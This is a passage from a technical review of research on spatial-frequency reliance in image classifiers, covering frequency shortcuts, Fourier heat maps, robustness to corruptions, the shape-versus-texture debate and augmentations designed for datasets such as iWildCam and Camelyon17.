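$p_j$ is the kernel's power (squared amplitude) at frequency $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that frequency in the pattern. The number $s$ is the strength of the pattern in the training data, $a$ is how much of it the network's predictions already reproduce, and $c$ is a constant that includes the learning rate. Power at each frequency grows in proportion to its current value, at a rate set by $w_j$. Growth stops at every frequency once $a$ reaches $s$.

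Suppose a pattern has two frequencies, A with weight 2 and B with weight 1. The factor $(s-a)$ is the same for both, so A's growth factor is always the square of B's. For example, when B has doubled, A has quadrupled. Let both start with a power of 0.01, let $s = 2.1$, and leave out constants so that $a = 2p_A + p_B$.

| Power at A | Power at B | Amount learned, $a$ | Share of $a$ due to A |
|---|---|---|---|
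| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 67% |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 91% |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 95% |

A is twice as strong as B in the data, but the kernel ends with ten times as much power at A as at B, and B has almost no influence. Smaller starting values increase this difference. If both start at 0.0001, the final ratio is about 100 to 1. A frequency that grew while the network learned one pattern also starts with an advantage when the network learns the next.

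The equation would be the same if A were the higher frequency. Pinson and colleagues call this a bias toward dominant frequencies and stress that the kernel needn't become a low-pass filter. The dominant frequencies in photographs are usually low, so He and colleagues still expect most networks to learn low spatial frequencies first.

The derivation holds for linear convolutional networks, which lack the nonlinear steps between layers that practical networks have. It also assumes slow learning, small random starting weights and patterns with no frequencies in common. In experiments on four CIFAR-10 classes, whose patterns do share frequencies, the kernel of a linear network still kept only a sparse set of frequencies. Pinson and colleagues then trained a deeper, nonlinear network on all ten classes. It learned the patterns in stages, as the theory predicts, but its error was lower than that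 of a linear network that had learned the same patterns, so it must have learned something that class averages don't contain.

Classifiers probably rely on texture, but it seems doubtful that Pinson and colleagues' result helps explain why, as they suggest it could. A zebra's stripes fall in a different place in every photograph, so they mostly cancel when we average the photographs, and for the same reason a linear network can't respond to them in every position. The equation explains much better why a network would quickly learn something coarse and fixed, such as a bright sky at the top of the frame. He and colleagues use the equation to justify a training method that alters amplitudes adversarially, but applying it to deep networks is an analogy.

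Separate evidence suggests that the training data also determine the order of learning in nonlinear networks. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Shunxin Wang, Raymond Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) made four sets of artificial images, each with four classes. In each set, one class contained frequencies from a single band, which ranged from the lowest quarter of the spectrum in one set to the highest in another. A ResNet-18 learned this class first in all four sets. This shows that networks don't always learn low frequencies first, but it doesn't show which of several equally useful bands a network would learn first, because the class was the easiest by design.

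### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that a network uses to recognize a class without the class's meaningful shape. Shunxin Wang and colleagues looked for shortcuts in ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their procedure, for one class, is as follows:

1. Remove a single frequency from the images of that class and record how much the network's loss increases. Repeat this for every frequency.
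2. Rank the frequencies by the increase and keep the top 5%. The result is the class's dominant frequency map.
3. Filter the test images of all ten classes so that only the frequencies in the map remain, and classify them.

The true positive rate is the share of the class's own images that the network still recognizes after filtering. The false positive rate is the share of images from the other nine classes that it now assigns to this class. When the true positive rate is high, the few remaining frequencies are enough for the network to recognize the class. When the false positive rate is high too, those frequencies also lead the network to choose this class for images of other objects. The group treats high values of both rates as the sign of a shortcut.

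| Network | Class | True positives, whole images | True positives, filtered | False positives, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | zebra | 96% | 80% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-18 | container ship | 94% | 54% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 3.6% |
| ResNet-18 | airliner | 96% | 8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | airliner | 90% | 54% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-50 | container ship | 94% | 70% | 22.9% |
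| VGG16 | container ship | 96% | 70% | 42.0% |

In ResNet-18, the group found shortcuts for zebras and container ships. The Siamese cat's frequencies were also enough for the network to recognize the class, but they seldom caused it to classify other images as Siamese cats. The zebra result fits the spectra, since zebra photographs have unusually high amplitudes at middle and high frequencies. Zebras were also among the first classes the network learned, and it classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with high confidence. The larger ResNet-50 had a weaker zebra shortcut but learned a new one for airliners.

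The container ship result is harder to interpret. All three networks have the supposed shortcut, but VGG16 also classified 42% of the other classes' filtered images as container ships. Perhaps these networks simply tend to predict "container ship" when an image is badly degraded. The true positive rates are still well above the false positive rates, so the remaining frequencies do contain information about ships.

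The same doubt applies to the claim that shortcuts transfer between architectures. The group used the maps of a ResNet-18 trained on stylized images to filter images for a vision transformer, which then recognized 82% of the Siamese cats and 92% of the container ships. For the cats, this does look like a shared shortcut, since the ResNet itself recognized 98% of them when filtered with the same map. But the ResNet recognized only 6% of the filtered ships, so there was no ship shortcut to transfer.

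To test how shortcuts affect accuracy on other data, Shunxin Wang and colleagues collected drawings, paintings, toys and other renditions of ten related classes. They replaced zebras with horses, and counted the ResNet-18 as correct when it classified a horse as a zebra. It did so for 3% of the horses, compared with an average accuracy of 37% over the ten classes. The group blames the stripe shortcut, but stripes distinguish zebras from horses, so it is odd to count this result as a failure. They also report above-average results for fishing vessels and tabby cats, where the shortcut features were still present. Their figures support this for fishing vessels in five of six networks, but for tabby cats in only one.

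### Shortcuts in networks trained on all of ImageNet

Testing frequencies one at a time is slow and misses frequencies that matter only in combination. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Shunxin Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) used a random search instead. They divide the spectrum into large patches, try many random selections of 60% of them, and keep the selections that give the lowest loss for a class. They repeat this within the selected patches, using smaller patches each time, and after six rounds about 5% of the spectrum remains. Searching all 1,000 classes took about nine days on one GPU, and they estimate that the older method would have taken almost a year.

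On ImageNet-10, the two methods gave very different results for the same type of network, ResNet-18. With the older maps, it recognized 2% of oxen, 8% of airliners and 14% of frogs. With maps of about the same size from the new search, it recognized 90%, 88% and 78%. A small set of frequencies was therefore enough to recognize most images in these classes, despite their low scores in the earlier experiment. More than one set can work for a class, since repeated searches on CIFAR-10 found different frequencies for the same class. These produced similar-looking strips in the filtered images.

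The new study found classes of this kind in two convolutional networks and two transformers trained on ImageNet. The most extreme was "window screen", a fine mesh. ResNet-18 recognized 66% of the whole photographs but 94% of the filtered ones, so the content that the filter removed had been hurting recognition. The networks did better on shortcut classes than on others when tested on new photographs and ImageNet-C, which mostly preserve texture, but worse when tested on cartoons, paintings and toys. The network with the most shortcut classes, a compact transformer, scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C, while a ResNet-50 with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs scored 48.9%.

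Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio count a class as a shortcut class whenever the true positive rate is high enough, and ignore false positives. This makes their test much weaker, particularly because their search looks for any filter that makes the network predict a given class. Some of their "shortcuts" may be filters that make the network classify any photograph as a frog, and others may leave the object's outline intact. The comparison between classes also has a simpler explanation. Classes with a distinctive texture should be easy to recognise in photographs and harder in cartoons, whether or not the network has neglected their shape.

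### Textured images and large pretrained encoders

Most of this work used photographs of objects, but Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tissue slides, fabrics, ground surfaces and other images in which texture matters more than outline. They trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, then removed one narrow band of frequencies at a time from the test images. Removing the lowest band alone lowered accuracy by 28% on ground surfaces and 24% on colon tissue. This band contains only the average level of each color channel, which in tissue is largely the stain color, a spurious domain feature.

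They then trained new networks without the lowest frequencies. Accuracy on colon tissue rose from 84% to 88%, and the largest gain on any in-domain test was about 10%. In two tests on photographs with new kinds of background, the gains were 8% and 4%. So the original networks had relied on low frequencies even though higher ones were more useful, as we would expect if a frequency's dominance in the data affects what networks learn more than its predictive value does. Part of the gain may come from how the group rescaled each filtered training set to a standard spread of pixel values. With the lowest frequencies removed, this rescaling magnifies fine detail, which may make it easier to learn.

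Large pretrained models differ in how much they rely on the lowest frequencies. On the ground surfaces, removing the lowest band lowered performance by 14% for CLIP, 6% for DINOv2 and 3% for DINOv3. Both DINO models were pretrained on images without captions. Şirin and colleagues suspect that training with captions encourages attention to coarse features, and that CLIP's simpler augmentation adds to this, but they didn't test either idea separately.

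CLIP also relies heavily on fine detail. Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images for a large open version of CLIP without retraining it. On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, they counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Blurring raised the share of these that matched the shape from 60% to 96%, the same as for people. On a wider collection of distorted and stylized images, accuracy fell only from 78% to 72%. The model had evidently learned to recognize shapes but often followed the texture when both were visible.

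Other studies examine what an encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, retains at each frequency. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) divided the spectrum into 12 bands and used a linear formula to predict each band's share of an image's energy from the numbers inside CLIP and DINOv2. The average correlation between predicted and true shares was 0.26 to 0.42 at the first layer, 0.71 to 0.76 in the middle layers and 0.51 to 0.56 at the output. Predictions from the middle layers were good in every band, including the highest. Although a linear formula can extract this information, a classifier built on the encoder may not use it.

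*ResVision* (2026) tested a harder task, reconstructing a 32-by-32-pixel square from the single list of numbers that represents it in a vision-language model's image encoder. At the encoder's first step, a linear formula could recover waves as short as two pixels. After the whole encoder, it could recover only waves longer than about 42 pixels, which is wider than the square. This result is compatible with the earlier one, although they come from different encoders. The energy in a band depends only on amplitudes, while a reconstruction also needs the phases. An encoder can therefore retain a good estimate of how much fine texture an image contains while losing most of the information about where the lines in that texture are.

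## How much of the failure does frequency reliance explain?

Frequency reliance explains some failures on damaged images, especially noisy ones, but there is much less evidence that it explains failures on new cameras, hospitals or styles. A network can depend heavily on a band of frequencies and lose no accuracy if that band looks the same in the new domain. Frequency reliance explains a failure only if the shift changes a band the network uses and getting the network to use other bands reduces the drop in accuracy.

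### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map shows how easily each spatial frequency can disturb a classifier. Yin and colleagues make one by adding single waves to the test images:

1. Pick a frequency $(i,j)$ and make an image $U_{i,j}$ that contains only a wave of that frequency, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1.
2. Add this wave to a test image $X$, which gives $\tilde{X} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$. The number $v$ sets the strength of the wave, and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random.
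3. Do this for many test images, classify them, and record the error rate.
4. Repeat for the other frequencies, and color each point $(i,j)$ of the map according to its error rate.

Suppose a row of four gray pixels is [2, 2, 2, 2] and $v = 2$. The wave with one-pixel stripes is [½, −½, ½, −½]. Adding $v$ times this wave gives [3, 1, 3, 1], or [1, 3, 1, 3] if $r$ is −1. The wave of frequency zero is [½, ½, ½, ½], and adding it the same way gives an evenly brighter row, [3, 3, 3, 3]. Both waves change every pixel by 1, so if a classifier makes errors with one and not the other, the cause is the frequency, not the size of the change. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used $v = 4$, which changes a typical pixel by about an eighth of the range from black to white.

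They made heat maps for three networks, the first of which had ordinary training. The second was trained on images with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel. The third had adversarial training, which uses images with small changes computed to make the network give a wrong answer. Waves of all but the lowest frequencies caused many errors in the ordinary network. The other two networks made far fewer errors at high frequencies and slightly more at the lowest ones.

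### The trade-off between noise and fog

These heat maps suggest which corruptions each network should handle well. To find the frequencies that a corruption affects, Yin and colleagues subtracted the original image from the corrupted one and took the amplitude spectrum of the difference. Noise affects all frequencies about equally, but photographs have little amplitude at high frequencies, so the noise is strongest there relative to the image. Fog and loss of contrast mostly affect low frequencies. Training with noise should therefore raise accuracy on noisy images and lower it on foggy and low-contrast ones, and on CIFAR-10-C it did. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths of each corruption.

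| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on shot noise, the graininess of photographs taken in poor light, from 68% to 92%. But it lowered accuracy on fog from 90% to 72% and on low contrast from 82% to 57%. The pattern was the same on ImageNet-C, where accuracy rose from 43% to 68% on shot noise and fell from 57% to 47% on fog. Noise training did not help with every high-frequency corruption, however. It slightly lowered accuracy on motion blur, which removes fine detail.

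The trade-off can be avoided. AutoAugment, a mixture of image operations chosen by automated search for accuracy on undamaged images, improved accuracy on noise, fog and contrast together. The researchers had removed its brightness and contrast operations, so the network hadn't trained on those corruptions directly.

The strongest support for the frequency account comes from networks that filter their input, because the filter directly controls which frequencies they can use. On ImageNet-C, a network with a low-pass filter was more accurate than the ordinary one on shot noise (49% against 43%) and much less accurate on fog (40% against 57%). A network with a high-pass filter scored 38% on shot noise and 65% on fog. The frequency account predicts both results. On CIFAR-10-C, however, the high-pass filter lowered accuracy on fog as well, although by much less than on noise.

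Some evidence also comes from camera traps. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) modified versions of CLIP and measured how strongly each one responded to different frequency bands. They gradually replaced one band of a photograph with the same band from a photograph of another class and recorded how much the model's score for a class changed during the replacement. Versions with a higher ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency response tended to do better on out-of-distribution tests, including the camera-trap dataset iWildCam.

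Chang and colleagues changed the ratio in CLIP's convolutional versions by smoothing the activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between layers. This raised the ratio in the ResNet-50 version from 1.59 to 2.42, almost entirely by weakening the response to high frequencies. But smoothing also lowers the network's function frequency, so either change could have caused the improvement. The vision transformers they tested generally needed less of this sort of change, and some did best with a change in the opposite direction.

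### The fog-noise experiment

If a corruption does harm because of the frequencies it affects, training on noise with the same frequencies should help. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise". They measured how strongly fog changes each frequency on average, generated random noise with the same average strengths, and trained a network on images with this noise added.

The network became less accurate on fog. It scored 91% at the lowest severity and 46% at the highest, compared with 96% and 74% for ordinary training. Yet its heat map showed that it had become more robust to single waves of low frequency, the band that fog affects. So a better heat map in one band doesn't guarantee better accuracy on corruptions that affect that band.

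Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are harder for networks to ignore than high ones because photographs contain much more of them. This may be part of the answer, but a simpler problem with the experiment's premise is that an amplitude spectrum leaves out the phases.

Loss of contrast is the clearest case. Halving the contrast of an image $X$ moves every pixel halfway toward the average brightness $m$, so the change is

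$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(X - m),$$

which is a faint negative of the image itself. Every edge stays in place and only becomes weaker. Noise with the same amplitude spectrum has random phases, so it covers the picture with dark and light blotches unrelated to the object and can hide its outline. Fog also fades the picture, in addition to laying a haze over it. A network that has learned to see through blotches has had no practice with faded edges. Gaussian noise doesn't have this problem as a stand-in for shot noise, because both add grain that is mostly unrelated to the shapes in the picture.

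### Forty-eight versions of one network

Yin and colleagues compared six training methods on CIFAR-10-C and five on ImageNet-C. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet images. They kept the architecture fixed because it also affects robustness, so a correlation between a bias and robustness across different architectures may not be due to the bias. The networks were trained in different ways, including with many augmentations, adversarial training, pretraining without labels followed by training with labels, and newer training recipes.

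They measured three kinds of bias:

- Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all shape or texture answers on mixed images, such as a bear with the surface of a clock.
- Low-frequency and high-frequency bias come from filtered test photographs. Each is the accuracy on filtered photographs divided by the accuracy on whole ones, averaged over four filters.
- The critical band is the range of frequencies in which added noise makes the network fail. Gavrikov and Keuper add noise at one frequency range at a time to gray, low-contrast photographs, and fit a bell curve to the region where accuracy drops below half of its noise-free level. In earlier work by Subramanian and colleagues, people had a band one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is twice its lowest, and networks had wider ones.

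They then computed rank correlations between these measures and accuracy in four groups of tests: new photographs similar to the training set, corrupted or unusually difficult photographs, drawings and other renditions, and adversarial attacks. No bias predicted accuracy in all four groups. Results for some of the individual networks show why. ImageNet-R, in the last column, consists of cartoons, paintings, toys and similar renditions.

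| Training | Shape bias | Low-frequency bias | High-frequency bias | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 41.1% | 36.2% |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 30.7% | 33.1% |
| DeepAugment | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 54.4% | 42.3% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 59.5% | 46.8% |
| Stylized images only | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 39.8% | 40.2% |

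DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through randomly altered image-processing networks. A network trained this way has almost the same low-frequency bias as one trained with strong adversarial training, but the two differ by 24 points on ImageNet-C. The network trained on stylized images, whose textures are unrelated to their classes, has a shape bias of 0.81 but does slightly worse on ImageNet-C than the ordinary network.

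Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias was correlated only with robustness to adversarial attacks. High-frequency bias had a moderate to strong positive correlation with accuracy in the other three groups, including the corrupted photographs and the drawings. Most of these results don't fit the usual explanation, which is that networks fail because they depend on high frequencies and would be robust if they relied more on low ones. The explanation fits a little better without the adversarially trained networks, because low-frequency bias then had a moderate positive correlation with accuracy in every group except the similar photographs.

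So relying on low frequencies and relying on high frequencies may be compatible. The network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix has the highest low-frequency bias of all 48 networks and the second-highest high-frequency bias, and it did best on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. A network that can classify an image from any of several bands should lose less accuracy when a shift damages one of them. Gavrikov and Keuper didn't test this directly, but it fits their figures better than the idea that one band is good and another bad.

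The high-frequency correlation should also be read with caution because the scores are so low. The ordinary network kept only about 1% of its accuracy on high-pass photographs, and even the best network kept only 13%. (Yin and colleagues got much higher scores from fine detail, but with networks trained on it.) Accuracy in the other tests rose quickly as the high-frequency score increased from zero, then leveled off or fell. Gavrikov and Keuper also worry that frequency shortcuts might produce the correlation, though they doubt that so many different test sets would share the same shortcuts.

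Adversarial training complicates all of these results. Fifteen of the 48 networks come from one series of training runs that differ only in the type and strength of the attack, including one run at strength zero. These networks resemble each other far more than the others do, and trends within the series often differ from those outside it. For example, accuracy in this series first rises and then falls as shape bias increases, which a rank correlation can't capture. The networks trained against strong attacks also have almost no high-frequency bias and low accuracy on most tests, which probably explains part of the positive correlation.

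The critical band was no better at predicting accuracy. Networks with a narrower band tended to score higher on similar and corrupted photographs, but with many exceptions, and the band's center frequency didn't correlate with accuracy on any group of tests. The measurement is also coarse, since a dozen differently trained networks received the same width and center. The study is correlational, so it doesn't show whether changing any of these biases would change accuracy.

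### The dispute over texture

Much of the interest in frequency comes from the belief that ImageNet networks recognize textures and neglect shapes. Fine texture lies mostly at high frequencies, so relying on texture would explain why noise, blur and changes of style cause so many errors. The belief rests largely on a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, which used the mixed shape-and-texture images described above.

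Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the experiment was unfair to the networks. The "texture" in the mixed images often contained pieces of the source object's outline and color. It also covered both the object and the background, which gave the networks far more texture than shape to work with. The human volunteers answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

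They instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut photographs into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, or used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape too. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks retained.

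| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel, and that better training makes it much less fragile. CLIP nearly matched the human results.

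The drop to 28% is hard to reconcile with a network that needs only texture, because each shuffled piece keeps its texture. But the 80% and 28% results are only roughly comparable. By the group's own measurements, a bilateral filter of nearly the same strength left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so the shuffle should hurt performance more. Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet, which the group's texture scores can't reflect because they are capped at the original image's value.

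*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises further problems with the original experiment. Kim and colleagues showed some of the mixed images to volunteers and found little agreement about the textures, with a score of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose among all 1,000 classes, they named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. Shape bias is also a ratio, so a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. These problems weaken the shape-bias results from the 48 networks, which used the same images and ratio. Kim and colleagues think the study by Burgert and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't fully account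 for low-level texture.

The frequency account does not depend heavily on whether networks rely on texture or local shape. The edges of an ear or a wheel also need high frequencies, so noise and blur would hurt a network that relies on local shape too. But the dispute does undermine the inference that a network ignores shape because it uses high frequencies. The features a network relies on also depend on the images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five satellite datasets and five medical ones, and found that texture mattered most for the satellite images and that color mattered unusually often for the medical ones, so no single frequency band can be the wrong one to use in all of these fields.

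### Changing a network's frequencies during training

An experiment that changes a network's frequency reliance can show whether that reliance causes failures, which correlations can't. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment for adversarial attacks in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, starting with networks trained so that their internal representations resembled brain scans of people looking at pictures. These networks resist attacks better than ordinary ones, especially when the scans come from later stages of the visual system.

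The researchers measured which frequencies each network relied on by attacking it and taking the amplitude spectrum of the successful attacks. They assumed that an attack concentrates on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. The more robust networks relied more on very low frequencies, below 3.5 cycles per image, and on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image that people need for recognizing objects. The rank correlation between reliance and robustness was 0.87 for the low band and 0.98 for the middle band. These correlations alone would suggest that reliance on the middle band explains almost all of the difference in robustness between networks.

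Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on these bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they randomized the phases outside the chosen band but kept the amplitudes. This destroys shapes at the other frequencies, so only the chosen band remains useful. The networks came to rely more on the chosen band, but those that relied on the middle band became less robust, especially when 50% of the images were altered. Those that relied on low frequencies made modest gains in robustness at best, even though they shifted toward low frequencies much more than the brain-guided networks had. Training for both bands together also reduced robustness.

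The near-perfect correlation was therefore misleading. Shao and colleagues think that brain-guided training improves the representation as a whole, and that the change in frequencies is a by-product. Their experiment used a small network, a ResNet-18 trained on 50 ImageNet classes, and training on partly scrambled photographs may itself do some harm because the images are so strange. The experiment also tested attacks rather than new domains, and performance on the two can differ. In Chang and colleagues' CLIP experiments, networks that were biased toward low frequencies did better on OOD tests but worse against direct attacks.

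### When low frequencies are the problem

In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) describe networks that rely too much on low frequencies. They photographed prostate tissue at ten infrared wavelengths, then stained the same sections in the usual way and photographed them in color. A ResNet-50 trained on the infrared images classified 76.4% of patches from new patients correctly, compared with 83.9% for one trained on the stained images, even though infrared images contain more chemical information, which should make tumors easier to detect.

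The infrared images contained the necessary information. Oh and colleagues used a second network to convert them into artificial stained images, and a classifier trained on these reached 83.2%. The difference came from what the classifiers learned to use. More than 70% of the infrared network's response came from frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, while about half of the stained-image network's response came from frequencies above 56. When the group replaced each patch with its average color and retrained, the stained-image network lost more than 20 points of accuracy. The infrared network lost less than half a point, so it had been getting almost nothing from the arrangement of the tissue.

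Oh and colleagues explain this through simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn easy patterns first. The average infrared spectrum alone was enough to classify about 83% of the training patches, so the network gained little from learning harder patterns. Color in the stained images is less informative, so the network trained on those images had to learn about tissue structure as well. The low frequencies in the infrared images weren't spurious, since they predicted tumors in new patients reasonably well, but the problem was that the infrared network learned little else.

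Using high frequencies more didn't necessarily improve accuracy either. When the group compressed the ten wavelengths to three with a small trained network, high frequencies rose from 8% to 28% of the classifier's response, but accuracy fell slightly, to 74.3%. Nineteen generic remedies, including MixUp, random color changes and newer architectures, gained 0.1 to 4.0 points on the original infrared images.

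The study used tissue from only 14 patients, and its main accuracies have margins of error of four to five percentage points. Experts labeled the tumors on the stained images, which may have favored the network trained on those images. The test patients also came from the same hospital and instrument as the training patients, so the study shows a failure to generalize to new people, not a domain shift in the strict sense. Still, it is a clear counterexample to the idea that low-frequency features generalize better.

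### What the frequency account can claim

Frequency reliance best predicts failures caused by high-frequency damage unrelated to the picture's content, such as sensor noise. For this kind of damage, a heat map is a useful guide to how a network will perform, and training that reduces the network's response to high frequencies usually helps, though it somewhat lowers accuracy on foggy or low-contrast images. For low-frequency changes, the prediction can be badly wrong, as the fog noise shows.

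Frequency reliance is an even weaker general explanation of failure in new domains, because a single frequency band can contain both robust and spurious features. In a camera-trap photograph, the lowest frequencies contain robust domain features, such as the color of the savanna, and spurious ones, such as the brightness of a particular clearing. A network that stopped using the band would lose both. To explain why a classifier fails at a new hospital or with a new camera, we would need to know which features within the band changed and whether they had ever been good evidence for the class, which we can't learn from a frequency profile alone.

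## How do generic augmentations compare with ones designed for a dataset?

Augmentations designed for a dataset have generally done better on new domains than generic ones. In the main comparison, on three datasets, Gao and colleagues found that they beat the best generic method by 3 to 15 points. But someone has to know which differences between the domains are spurious, and the method may need extra annotation, such as an outline of every animal. Designed augmentations may do better because they randomize spurious domain features while keeping robust ones, or because they make some training images look like the test images.

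### Pasting animals onto other backgrounds

For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues used a method they call Copy-Paste (Same Y), where Y stands for the label. It treats a training photograph as follows:

1. If the label is "empty", leave the photograph alone.
2. Otherwise, cut out the animal using a mask that marks its pixels.
3. Find the training cameras that have photographed the same species, and pick one of their empty frames at random.
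4. Paste the animal onto that frame and keep the label.

The method can use 48,021 empty frames from the training set. It changes a random share of the photographs, between 50% and 90% depending on tuning.

Step 3 uses knowledge of the dataset. An elephant may now appear in front of two trees or ten, but still only in places where elephants live. The list of species seen by each camera serves as a rough substitute for habitat labels, and an earlier project had already produced the masks with an animal detector and a segmentation program.

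To check the substitute, the group also pasted animals only onto backgrounds from the same country. The OOD score was 36.7, compared with 36.5 for the species rule. The similar scores are weak confirmation, because only about half the cameras had known coordinates and the group treated all the others as one country. The species rule also can't break the accidental link between a species and a background if only one training camera has seen that species, because the method then always pastes the animal onto that same camera's background. Such species are likely to be rare ones, which macro F1 weights as heavily as common ones.

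The BirdCalls version cuts a bird's call out of the spectrogram and pastes it onto a recording without birds from the same region. It then varies the spectrogram's color to imitate different microphone settings. This needs more annotation because experts had to draw a box around each call in time and pitch.

### Varying the stain

Pathologists usually color tissue with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A stain lets through a certain fraction of the light, and twice as much stain lets through the square of that fraction. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to separate the stains. Stain Color Jitter, a method that Tellez and colleagues introduced in 2018, works in four steps:

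1. For a pixel with red, green and blue values $x$, compute $-\log(x+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that avoids the logarithm of zero.
2. Multiply by the inverse of a fixed matrix $M$ that describes the color of each stain. The result, $S = -\log(x+\epsilon)\,M^{-1}$, gives the amounts of hematoxylin, eosin and a third stain called DAB.
3. Replace $S$ with $\alpha S + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is a random number close to 1 and $\beta$ a random number close to 0. Gao and colleagues let each vary by up to 0.05 or 0.1.
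4. Convert back to a color, $x' = \exp[-(\alpha S+\beta)M] - \epsilon$.

For a single stain with $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\beta = 0$, a dark nucleus that lets through 50% of the light now lets through 46.7%, while a pale area goes from 90% to 89.1%. The nucleus darkens more, as it would on a slide with a stronger stain, whereas an ordinary brightness change could darken both by the same amount. The shapes of the cells stay the same.

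This method requires only a published matrix and the judgment that stain color is unrelated to the diagnosis, so the images need no annotation. However, *TAP-Path* (2026), a study of cancer classification, uses only mild changes in contrast and brightness because appearance that depends on the stain can carry diagnostic information.

Hospitals also differ in more than stain. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) looked at how the pathology foundation model Phikon-v2 represents patches from the five Camelyon hospitals. The patches grouped by hospital, not by whether they contained tumor. The three hospitals that shared a scanner model formed one group, and the other two, each with a different scanner, formed their own. Stain jitter can imitate a scanner's effect on color, but not a difference in sharpness.

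### Scores on new domains

The table gives OOD scores from Gao and colleagues, as macro F1 for iWildCam and BirdCalls and as accuracy for Camelyon17. The last group before the designed augmentations is invariance methods, which are meant to make the network ignore everything that differs between domains. LISA mixes images of the same class from different domains. DANN and its variant CDAN train the network so that a second network can't predict which domain an image came from. DeepCORAL aligns the statistics of the network's features across domains, and IRM is meant to find features for which the same final classifier works best in every domain.

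| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| RandAugment | 33.3 | 75.3 | – |
| Cutout (blanks out a square) | 32.6 | – | – |
| MixUp | 28.9 | 69.4 | 26.3 |
| CutMix | 28.4 | 60.9 | – |
| Random low-pass or high-pass filter | – | – | 31.8 |
| Noise reduction | – | – | 31.6 |
| LISA | 29.6 | 73.6 | 29.4 |
| DANN or CDAN | 28.6 | 64.5 | 27.0 |
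| DeepCORAL | 30.3 | 62.3 | 27.7 |
| IRM | 27.8 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| Designed for the dataset | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

Every method got ten tuning runs, so the comparison looks fair in that respect. The scores are averages over 5 training runs for iWildCam and 20 each for BirdCalls and Camelyon17. Standard errors are at most 0.6 points on iWildCam, about 1 on BirdCalls and mostly 1 to 3 on Camelyon17, so the lead of the designed augmentations is not due to chance.

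The iWildCam result is probably a better guide than the Camelyon17 result to how much designing an augmentation helps. The Camelyon17 networks started from random weights, and most of the 25 points that stain jitter added could also have come from pretraining. The pretrained DenseNet that Wang and colleagues tested scored 91.4% at the new hospital without any stain augmentation, and the best method that they classed as a generic augmentation reached 92.2%. On iWildCam, where the network was pretrained on ImageNet, the designed augmentation led by 3.2 points.

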